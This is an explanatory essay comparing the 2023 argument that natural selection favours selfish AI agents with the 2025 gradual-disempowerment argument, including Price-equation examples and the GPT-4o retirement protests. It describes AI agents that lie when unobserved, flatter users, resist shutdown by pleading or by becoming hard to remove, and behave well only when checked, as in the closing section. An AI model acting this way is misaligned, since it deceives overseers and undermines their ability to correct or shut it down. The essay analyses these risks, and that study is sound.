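# From selfish AI agents to institutions that no longer need people: the 2023 natural-selection argument and the 2025 gradual disempowerment argument

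## The two arguments and the terms they use

Gradual loss of control is the possibility that ordinary business and political decisions could slowly shift control of the future from people to artificial intelligence, without a sudden takeover. Two papers argue that this could happen. In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued that competition among many AI systems will tend to favour selfish ones, and that this could end human control. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argued that economies, states and cultures could stop serving people once they stop needing them, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Both papers depart from an older picture of how AI might go badly wrong.

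### The sudden-takeover picture

The worry that machines might come to dominate their makers is older than computers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and the mathematician I. J. Good. She treats another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, as representative of the modern version, though she credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with earlier, more informal statements of it. In 2002 Bostrom warned that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human, goals that lead it to use its intellectual advantage to wipe them out.

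The warning rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have any goal, harmless or harmful. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It removes people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain material for paperclips. It does this without malice or a sinister goal. In a similar example, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers so that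 it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of existential risk. She uses "existential risk" to mean the possibility of an outcome that kills off humanity or puts its potential to thrive into irreversible decline. On the decisive view, this outcome comes about through an abrupt, large-scale event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he understands catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She contrasts this with an accumulative view, on which smaller harms from AI, including disinformation and cyberattacks, build up and weaken societies until some shock causes a collapse.

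The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) had earlier attempted a less sudden story in *What failure looks like*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Half of the essay concerned machine learning that makes people better at getting what they can measure, which may not be what they care about. The other half concerned AI systems that seek influence and become common because they tend to grow in power and number. When Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that readers would overlook the robot armies at the end of the story, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would still follow, perhaps about a year after things went badly wrong.

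### The two theses

Hendrycks keeps AI systems as the actors but doubts that only one will matter. He finds it more reasonable to expect many agents that spread gradually and improve task by task than a single system that goes almost overnight from incompetence to mastery of everything and then escapes the lab. If there are many systems, it matters which of them spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the 2023 paper, Hendrycks (2024) argues that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control and pose catastrophic risks.

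"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Selection requires only variation among systems, resemblance between one version and the next, and differences in how fast they spread, so it doesn't depend on biology. Hendrycks states his conclusion with varying confidence. Early in the paper he writes that evolutionary forces could give the most influential agents selfish tendencies, by the end he writes that AIs will likely be selfish, and in the slides he writes "will be". He fears a population of AIs that acts like an invasive species and displaces humans.

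Hendrycks wrote for readers well outside machine learning and assumed no technical training. The paper explains evolution through lions, liver flukes and web browsers, and ends by appealing to the corporations and nations developing AI to cooperate and relieve the competitive pressure. He released it as a preprint, a paper posted publicly without waiting for a journal or conference to review it, and it seems to have remained one. Revsine (2026), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a page for a talk to a Johns Hopkins group on deep learning in genomics, still lists the preprint's fourth version in place of a journal.

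*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) moves further from the sudden-takeover picture, because its argument does not require hostile or power-seeking machines. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. But much of their influence, the paper argues, comes from these systems never having been able to run without human work and thought. As AI replaces people in one role after another, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one system can hasten losses in the others, since money shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. The end point would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the systems people depend on, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Their lay summary on the conference's website adds that extinction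 could plausibly follow, because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources and a humanity without influence might not keep that share.

The six authors, who also include Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, first circulated the paper as a preprint. It was then published as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* in the proceedings of the 42nd International Conference on Machine Learning, held from 13 to 19 July 2025 (*Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, volume 267, pages 81678–81688). The conference labels papers "Position" when they argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The paper's first audience was machine-learning researchers, but the authors also want help from economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, because they think no single discipline covers all the systems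 involved.

### An invented company

Alder Lamps, a fictional company, employs 300 people in a mid-sized town and sells desk lamps to shops, offices and households. Its managers turn marketing over to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own and adjusting them to the results. A chatbot that drafts an advertisement on request is hardly an agent in this sense. Alder's marketing agent writes the advertisement, buys space for it, tracks the sales figures and runs a new version by morning. A year later, another agent takes over purchasing, gathering quotes for aluminium and wiring and placing the orders. Finally, the company gives hiring to an agent that reads applications, interviews candidates by text message and recommends whom to take on. Each change saves money, and nobody at Alder ever decides that people should count for less.

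The fitness of an AI system is the rate at which others copy it, imitate it or keep it in use. Firms and ideas have fitness in the same sense. Suppose Alder had tried two purchasing agents from different suppliers, dropped one after three months and installed the other at a second factory, and that a rival lamp maker heard about the savings and bought the same product. The agent Alder kept has the higher fitness. Its way of working can also spread without exact copying, for example if the losing supplier rebuilds its own agent to work the same way. High fitness doesn't guarantee that an agent is good for Alder, because an agent that only looks useful to the managers can spread too.

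Researchers apply the word "alignment" to things of very different sizes. A single AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend. If Alder's managers tell the purchasing agent to cut costs and it finds a cheaper source of aluminium of the same quality, its behaviour is aligned. It is misaligned if it instead orders cheaper wiring that fails the safety standard and leaves this out of its report.

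Kulveit and colleagues extend the word "alignment" to societal systems, the large structures such as the economy, the state and culture that people act in and that shape their lives. A societal system is aligned to the extent that it serves people. An economy in which Alder can prosper only by making lamps that people want and paying wages that its workers will accept has at least some alignment. Kulveit and colleagues call alignment explicit when it comes from deliberate acts such as voting, and implicit when it comes from the system's need for human labour and thought. Their standard varies slightly, since the preprint's abstract refers to human interests and the proceedings abstract to human preferences. These can differ. For example, someone may prefer to watch another hour of short videos when sleep would be better for them.

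An economy can become misaligned even if every AI system in it stays aligned. The agents at Alder and every other firm in town might follow their instructions faithfully, and together still leave residents with no work that anyone will pay for. The authors therefore think this problem would remain even if the hard technical problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend were solved.

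Disempowerment is the loss of influence over what happens to oneself and one's society, and it comes in degrees. Suppose a buyer who used to negotiate Alder's aluminium contracts loses her job. She might live comfortably on a state payment, with better medicine and cheaper entertainment than before, but have no part in deciding what firms make or how the town develops. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment, because her share of influence has shrunk although her life is pleasant. It becomes absolute if she can no longer secure basic needs, for instance because automated firms outbid her for land and energy until she can't afford housing and heating. Gradual disempowerment is the process by which many small replacements of people by AI, like the three at Alder, add up to either condition for humanity at large, without a sudden takeover.

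Hendrycks would look at Alder and ask which agents get copied. Over several years the company and its rivals try dozens of them and keep those that bring results. Perhaps a marketing agent that exaggerates how long a lamp lasts outsells an honest one. Perhaps a purchasing agent survives a budget review because it has become so entangled in daily operations that removing it would stop production for a month. The managers asked only for sales and an uninterrupted supply of parts, but the agents that delivered them happened to be dishonest or hard to remove, and suppliers build the next versions on those agents.

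Kulveit and his co-authors could grant that all of Alder's agents are honest and easy to remove. They ask what happens to the 300 staff once the company, its customers and its government no longer need them. While Alder depended on its workers, it had to pay them enough to keep them and had to listen when they threatened to leave. With agents in the offices and robots on the factory floor, it no longer has to do either. If most orders now come from other automated firms, Alder may also earn more from cooling fans for data centres than from reading lamps for people. The government used to tax the wages of Alder's staff. It now taxes the company's profits, which do not depend on whether the staff are healthy, well educated or content with how it governs them.

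## How natural selection could produce selfish AI agents

Hendrycks expects firms, armies and governments everywhere to adopt AI agents that have worked for others, as a rival lamp maker does when it buys the purchasing agent that worked for Alder. After enough rounds of this, most systems in use descend from the ones that spread best. This process counts as natural selection if it meets three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. The individuals in a population must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and individuals with different traits must spread at different rates (differential fitness).

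### The Lewontin conditions

Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary mainly because people will want them to. People will adjust general-purpose assistants to their own needs, armies will want agents for defence, and companies will want agents that raise profits. He compares a varied population of agents to an army of warriors, nurses and technicians, which would probably beat an army of warriors only. He also cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which says that a population adapts faster the more variation it contains. Some people hope that AI systems would keep humans around to add variety to their decisions. Hendrycks replies that this may be so at first, but that a jury of adults doesn't become more accurate when toddlers join it.

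These points show that variety is useful, but not that there will be much of it. Hendrycks imagines a lab called OpenMind that discovers a simple recipe for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to develop a rival. The character of almost every agent then depends on the intentions of OpenMind's researchers, who happen to be trustworthy. He finds this scenario highly improbable. But an intermediate case seems quite possible, in which thousands of firms customise agents that all derive from a handful of base models. Selection can only work on differences between agents, and these agents might differ much more in their instructions than in their underlying dispositions.

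Retention requires only that each version of an agent resemble the one before it. A developer can copy an agent, or adjust it and add features, as Google does with its Chrome browser. One agent can also imitate another's behaviour or produce another's training data. Even a developer who trains a system from scratch usually reuses the architecture, datasets and training environments that worked last time.

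Natural selection can act on AI agents that have no offspring, because traits can also spread by imitation. Teachers pass ideas to pupils faithfully enough that modern chemistry descends in many ways from alchemy. In 2022 Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer and shifted its attention to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design thus spread into a competitor's product through imitation. Selection also needs something that lasts long enough to act on. Hendrycks argues that AI meets this condition even if it changes so quickly that today's systems look nothing like those of a few years ago, because neighbouring versions still resemble each other. He considers this fast evolution.

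Differential fitness hardly needs an argument, since people plainly adopt some AI systems more than others. Accuracy, low cost and adaptability all help.

The conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that meeting them is little evidence of danger. Hendrycks lists languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs as examples. He doesn't think everything that meets the conditions threatens humanity, because car designs can't act and political parties can't exist without people. AI agents can act, and might one day manage without people. Their behavior would then depend on which of their traits correlate with how widely they spread.

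### The Price equation

Biologists track such changes with a formula that George Price published in 1970. Hendrycks relies on it, though he doesn't write it out:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

Here z is one individual's trait, for example 1 for an agent with loose constraints on its behaviour and 0 for an agent with strict ones. Mean z is the population average, which in this example is the share of loose agents, and the left-hand side is the change in that share over one round. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, counting the original if it stays in use, and mean w is the population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. The "change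 in z" on the right is the average trait of an individual's copies minus the individual's own trait. E is the average over the starting population.

The covariance part therefore measures selection, and the part with E measures changes that happen during copying.

Suppose firms use 100 agents, 20 of them with loose constraints. Loose agents leave 1.2 copies each on average, strict agents leave 1.0, and all copies are exact. The next round has 24 loose agents and 80 strict ones, so mean w is 1.04. The covariance is the average of w × z, which is 0.24, minus the product of the two averages, 1.04 × 0.2 = 0.208. This leaves 0.032, and dividing by 1.04 gives about 0.031. The share of loose agents therefore rises from 20% to 23.1%, which matches a direct count of 24 out of 104.

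If the same advantage continues, agents with loose constraints exceed half of the population in the eighth round and 90% in the twentieth. This happens even if no manager prefers loose constraints, because each one only has to notice that some agents get slightly better results.

The number of years this takes depends on how long each round lasts. Hendrycks thinks rounds could become very short, because AI systems that edit their own code might change hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a round also includes finding out which version does better, and for a purchasing agent that means waiting for the aluminium to arrive.

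Changes made during copying can cancel the effect of selection. If suppliers tighten the constraints on about 13% of the copies made of loose agents, their share stays at 20%. If suppliers tighten more than one in six, loose agents eventually die out despite their advantage. Whether competing firms would keep making such corrections is part of the dispute over how far AI development resembles domestication.

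The equation also shows why selection needs all three Lewontin conditions. The covariance is zero if all agents have the same trait or if all leave the same number of copies. If copies don't resemble their originals, changes during copying cancel the effect of selection. The resemblance doesn't have to come from genes or birth, because the equation includes neither.

In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions more carefully, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must partly cause the difference in the number of copies. If loose agents spread only because their supplier charges less, the covariance between looseness and number of copies is positive, but looseness is not being selected for. A price cut by the other supplier could reverse the trend.

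The Price equation only describes how selection changes a trait's average, however, and it applies to kind traits as well as cruel ones. If scrupulous agents left 1.2 copies and unscrupulous ones 1.0, the same calculation would make scrupulous agents the majority in the eighth round. To argue that selection would produce selfish agents, Hendrycks needs reasons to think that selfish agents tend to leave more copies.

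### From selection to selfishness

His main reason is that an agent with fewer scruples has more options. Suppose Alder tells its marketing agent "don't break the law", while a competitor tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The competitor's agent can do everything Alder's can, plus some illegal things. The two usually behave identically, but occasionally a false claim about a lamp's energy use would win a large contract, and nobody would check it. The competitor's agent makes the claim and wins the contract, the competitor grows, and other firms copy its agent.

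Being willing to cheat isn't always an advantage when others know about it. A customer who suspects that an agent will cheat whenever it can do so safely might insist on an audit or buy elsewhere, and a manager might worry that an agent that hides things from regulators will hide things from her too. The advantage therefore depends on how often cheating goes unnoticed. Hendrycks expects people to judge agents mostly by results, since even developers don't fully understand how their systems reach them. If so, people will consider an agent successful even if it got its results by a harmful method that nobody detected.

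An agent can also spread by seeming more useful than it is. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be true. When those people are mistaken, they reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic system may well be popular even if it is bad for its users in the long run.

Systems that are hard to switch off also have an advantage, almost by definition, because a system that people have removed leaves no further copies. Hendrycks imagines agents that claim an easy off switch makes them less reliable, or that become essential to power grids and financial systems. Some might plead with their owners not to turn them off, whether or not they can feel anything. Agents also benefit from influence, since owners have a reason to grant more money, data and permissions to an agent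 that will usually do its job better with them.

He sketches how people could give up control. At first they check an agent's work carefully. After months without a mistake, they drop the checks to save time. They give it open-ended goals, such as running next year's marketing campaign, instead of detailed instructions. The agent then needs access to bank accounts and perhaps the power to hire and fire. Companies that won't give agents this much control lose business to competitors that will.

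These traits are only tendencies, and they can conflict. In his appendix, Hendrycks says that hoarding power can lower an agent's fitness, because an agent may do better by giving resources to other agents like itself. It might even sacrifice itself for them. An AI system obsessed with a single goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would probably not do well among competitors without such an obsession. This makes Hendrycks's account more realistic than Bostrom's, but it also makes it harder to say which traits selection will favor.

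The argument also depends on how broadly "selfish" is defined. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. By that standard, spreadsheet software also behaved selfishly when it took over bookkeepers' work. Under so broad a definition, selection will almost certainly favour selfish AI, because almost any successful product leaves someone worse off. But the catastrophe Hendrycks warns about requires agents that deceive people, resist shutdown and gather power, and evidence that AI systems replace workers doesn't show that they will do those things.

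The bleakest version of the argument concerns AI systems that can rewrite their own values. Humans care about beauty, pleasure and the people they love, and spend time and resources on them that they could have used to compete. Some AI systems might edit themselves to value only their own spread. Hendrycks expects these to outcompete the others, until all the systems that matter pursue fitness for its own sake. This outcome, which he calls fitness convergence, would eliminate every other value, including any concern for people that developers had instilled.

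I expect an AI system that cares about something else to have a strong reason not to make this edit, since its later self would abandon what it cares about now.

But fitness convergence can happen even if only a few systems make the edit, provided competition is so fierce that caring about anything besides fitness is a serious handicap. Where competition is less fierce, as it is for most people and firms today, other values can survive.

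### Why altruism might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced animals that help others. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group who have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives caring for larvae that aren't their own. If selection can produce helpers in nature, perhaps it could produce AI systems that help people. Hendrycks therefore goes through the known mechanisms behind altruism and cooperation and asks whether each would lead AI systems to help humans.

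Reciprocity is the exchange of favours, either directly between two individuals or through reputation, where those who help others receive more help themselves. It works even among selfish individuals if each has something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for them. Hendrycks thinks AI systems would have a reason to cooperate with people while the two are about equally capable. Once AI systems are far more capable, they could still trade favours among themselves, but people would have little to offer them. Kulveit and colleagues later argued similarly that whole economies and states serve people partly because they need people.

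Kin selection favours help to relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for such help can spread if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. Cost and benefit are both in numbers of offspring. For full siblings r is one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two.

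In the revised text of July 2023, Hendrycks appears to state this rule backwards, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. Dividing both sides of rb > c by b gives r > c/b, so the ratio has to be smaller than relatedness. Taken literally, his version would make sacrifice easiest between strangers. Reading the phrase as benefit divided by cost doesn't fix this, because that ratio has to exceed 1/r, not r. His conclusion still follows from the correct rule. If r between an AI system and a person is close to zero, rb is too, and almost any cost exceeds it.

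The r between people and AI systems isn't obviously zero, because Hendrycks defines selfishness in terms of information, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. However, an AI system that already holds this information doesn't need living people to pass it on. Between two exact copies of an agent, r is 1 and the rule becomes b > c, so each copy should help the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Kin selection would thus tend to make AI systems loyal to each other.

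Group selection has a similar drawback. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But a group holds together only if it does better than some of its members would on their own. If people add nothing, a group of people and AI systems will lose to a group of AI systems alone. Competition between groups can also be vicious. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack others without mercy.

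The remaining hope is that very intelligent systems would work out what is right and act on it. Hendrycks says this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems would follow them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three. A utilitarian system, which aims for as much total pleasure as possible, might decide that digital minds would use our space and energy more efficiently. A system that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would refuse to lie to us or kill us, but wouldn't necessarily care whether our lives went well. AI systems might also know what is right without doing it, as people often do.

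This shows only that moral reasoning isn't guaranteed to work, though it may still help. The arguments about reciprocity and groups assume that people will eventually have nothing useful to contribute. As long as AI systems rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, reciprocity gives even selfish ones a reason to cooperate. Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and institutions in which cooperators band together against bullies, and he bases his proposed remedies on them.

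### Has selection already begun?

Hendrycks believes that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, and it could only play chess. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and could master several games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then developed skills that their developers hadn't planned or predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although OpenAI had tried to prevent this. Hendrycks notes that researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI systems now talk about "steering" them.

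AI systems did become less transparent, but this is weaker evidence for Hendrycks's thesis than it may seem. Developers adopted deep learning because it worked better, despite its opacity. In terms of the more careful Lewontin conditions, opacity accompanied success but didn't cause it. An equally capable system that people could inspect might well have spread faster. Hendrycks could reply that safety still suffered, and that developers gave it up because they were competing. That supports his claim that competition can override caution, but it doesn't show that selection has favoured deception or the pursuit of power.

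He also describes automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI over humans. Once a machine can do a task, its speed and memory tend to make it much better at the task than humans. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a mind that fast could do 11 days of human thinking in a second. A clothing company that insisted on manual looms would soon lose to its competitors, and he expects the same of companies that insist on human staff.

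Automation shows selection among ways of doing a job. If Alder replaces a buyer with an agent, the agent has spread and human buying has become less common. But the buyer hasn't died or had fewer children, and she may find other work. Automation would threaten humanity the way one species can threaten another only if machines took over most of the roles through which people get income and influence, or competed with people directly for land and energy.

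### The protests over GPT-4o

One of Hendrycks's 2023 predictions has since been roughly tested. He predicted that people would become emotionally dependent on charming or funny AI systems, and that suggestions to destroy those systems would then cause outrage. People who relied on AI for companionship would resist turning it off, even if it was becoming dangerous in other ways.

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the default ChatGPT model for hundreds of millions of people. On 6 and 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring it back. Only paying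 users got it back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

Some observers saw GPT-4o as defending itself through its users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes how this supposedly worked. OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback, which rewarded responses that people found gratifying. The more it pleased people, the more they used it, and the more likely they were to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon argued that the campaign was evidence of a problem. He called the model "insufficiently aligned" and said it was prone to sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. The supposed mechanism is very close to what Hendrycks had predicted, and it requires no intention on the model's part.

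Attachment wasn't the only motive, though. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai concludes that the forced switch also mattered, because it turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so these percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted a much larger set of posts by theme, also found that many were about OpenAI's conduct and users' rights. By contrast, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement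 about lost capability.

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* reported that a petition to keep it gathered more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI still retired it on the same day as GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, so its devoted following didn't help it outlast them.

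The model stayed available longer elsewhere. Business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access to several versions through the API, the interface for building products on OpenAI's models. The oldest was due to close on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining text versions on 14 January 2027. Their continued availability is weak evidence for the power of attachment, since companies often keep old software running for customers whose products depend on it.

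So attachment, together with practical dependence and anger at OpenAI, probably extended GPT-4o's life, but not for long. OpenAI says that feedback from the model's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which received improvements to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Three days before the shutdown, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users were trying to recreate the model themselves. Such imitation is enough for retention, so a trait can outlive the model that made it popular. The newer models didn't satisfy everyone, however. One Reddit user quoted by Mint called GPT-5.2 patronising and threatened to cancel their subscription.

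A single case also can't establish the covariance the argument depends on. That would require data from many models on how attached people were to each one and how long it stayed in use or how widely others imitated it. GPT-4o had been the default for a huge number of people, so it might have had thousands of devoted users even if it was no more endearing than other models. It is also unclear whether its appeal came at users' expense, as selfishness in Hendrycks's sense requires. Roon thought it did, but one user wrote on Reddit that the model had renewed their will to live.

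*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the campaign was still going in October 2026. On 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without its training data or methods. At present OpenAI can retire GPT-4o by no longer running it, even if many people object. If the weights were public, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, copy it or build new versions from it, and OpenAI could no longer decide when it disappears.

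## Whether human choice of AI systems blocks the selfish outcome

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), think a comparison with dog breeding undermines Hendrycks's argument. Breeders have mostly used their control over dogs to produce animals that are gentle with people. OpenAI has much the same control over GPT-4o, because nobody else can decide whether the model is kept or dropped as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, so the conditions alone don't give us reason to expect selfish AI.

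### Degrees of natural selection

The Lewontin conditions are a minimum, and processes that meet them may otherwise have little in common. Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose work Hendrycks uses in his appendix, grades such processes by their position in what he calls a Darwinian space. Its dimensions include how faithful the copying is, whether small design changes have only small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Animals evolving in the wild are close to the paradigm case. Empires are far from it, because they grow and displace one another but have no distinct offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than others.

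Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from the paradigm case of natural selection. AI developers can take ideas from competitors, open models and systems several generations old, so lines of descent are more tangled than in animals, which inherit their traits from one or two parents. Engineers can also throw out a design and start again, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Aircraft designers rely on aerodynamics as well as trial and error, and AI developers use what they know to decide which variants to build and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think choosing what to keep matters more, because a breeder who selects which offspring to breed from can achieve a great deal even if the variation is random.

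Unlike animal evolution, AI development lets designers borrow from other systems and make large changes at once, but these differences don't obviously make it safer. Bacteria often swap genes across lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A large design change can produce a dangerous system as easily as a harmless one. The case against Hendrycks therefore depends mainly on human foresight and on the goals of the people who have it.

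### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems fully domesticated so far. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 didn't produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. Some developers let programs compete and reproduce inside a computer, but the developers still decide when to start, what counts as success and when to stop.

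In his appendix, Hendrycks acknowledges that breeding differs from selection in the wild, but he sets the difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the Lewontin conditions hold, but they accuse him of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he shows that AI development is natural selection in a sense broad enough to include dog breeding, then expects the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. An urge to stay alive and gather resources helps almost any wild animal leave more offspring, but owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding.

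This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's analogies with animals, but it doesn't answer his argument that agents with fewer scruples have more options and so can get better results. Managers who keep those agents are choosing deliberately, as breeders do, but their foresight helps only if they can find out how the agents got their results and would object to the methods.

Boudry and Friederich also object to calling AI systems selfish merely because they spread. Cocker spaniels spread because breeders like their floppy ears, and it adds nothing to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing cute puppies. The same applies to a chatbot that spreads because customers enjoy talking to it. This is a good reason to reject Hendrycks's broadest definition of selfishness, but customers' tastes may still be harmful, as the popularity of sycophantic answers suggests.

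Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the paper, adds that cattle still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. AI developers don't have to start from wild animals as breeders did, and Boudry thinks they should aim for systems without any instinct for self-preservation. However, language models learn from the writing of people, who want to stay alive and sometimes lie, and the models may pick up these tendencies.

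### Adding breeders to the arithmetic

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar objection in April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments. He asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of them. According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked how well validated a model should be before someone in Hendrycks's position announces such a figure.

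Cowen wanted any model to include two factors, one of which is that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that their choices would favour ruthless systems, since few people look for ruthless employees or research assistants.

The other factor is contracts. Economists use principal-agent models to study how a principal, such as an employer, can motivate an agent whose effort is hard to observe. The usual solution is to make pay depend on results. In principle, the right contract can make an agent that doesn't mind risk work as hard as it would under perfect supervision. The principal has to protect a risk-averse agent from bad luck, which weakens the agent's incentive to work. Cowen expected that even risk-averse AI systems would usually do a fair amount of work, and that people would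 stop investing in any that did none.

Contracts of this kind need a reward that the AI system cares about and a result that the principal can measure. The second requirement is a problem in the cases Hendrycks worries about most. If Alder rewards its marketing agent for sales, it also rewards the agent for a sale won by lying about a lamp's energy use.

Cowen's first factor is easier to model. In the earlier population of 20 loose and 80 strict agents, loose agents leave 1.2 copies each and strict ones 1.0. If operators dislike loose agents and remove a quarter of them before anyone copies them, loose agents leave 0.9 copies on average. The next round then has 18 loose agents and 80 strict ones, so the loose share falls from 20% to 18.4%. The covariance between looseness and fitness in the Price equation has turned negative. If operators keep removing loose agents at this rate, the share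 drops below 10% in the eighth round and below 1% in the thirty-first.

Operators could also leave loose agents alone and have suppliers correct some of their copies. Correcting about 13% of those copies offsets the continuing selection for looseness and holds the loose share at 20%, as before, because on average 20.8 of the next round's 104 agents are then loose.

In this example, looseness eventually disappears if operators cull more than one loose agent in six, or if suppliers correct more than one loose copy in six. Culling at a lower rate only delays the point at which every agent is loose, whereas correcting at a lower rate leaves a stable mixture, because loose agents gain less on the rest as they become more common. If suppliers corrected 10% of loose copies in every round, the loose share would rise to 40% and stay there. If they corrected 5%, it would rise to 70%.

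*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. But a model of people breeding AI systems also needs an estimate of how often they recognise the trait they want to remove. That matters more than whether they discard the systems that have the trait or correct them.

### When breeders can't see the trait

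Suppose 2 of the 20 loose agents behave strictly whenever anyone is likely to check. Operators cull the other 18 as before, so those leave 0.9 copies on average. The two pass every check and still get the better results that looseness makes possible, so they leave 1.2, compared with 1.0 for strict agents.

| Round | Visibly loose agents | All loose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18% | 20% |
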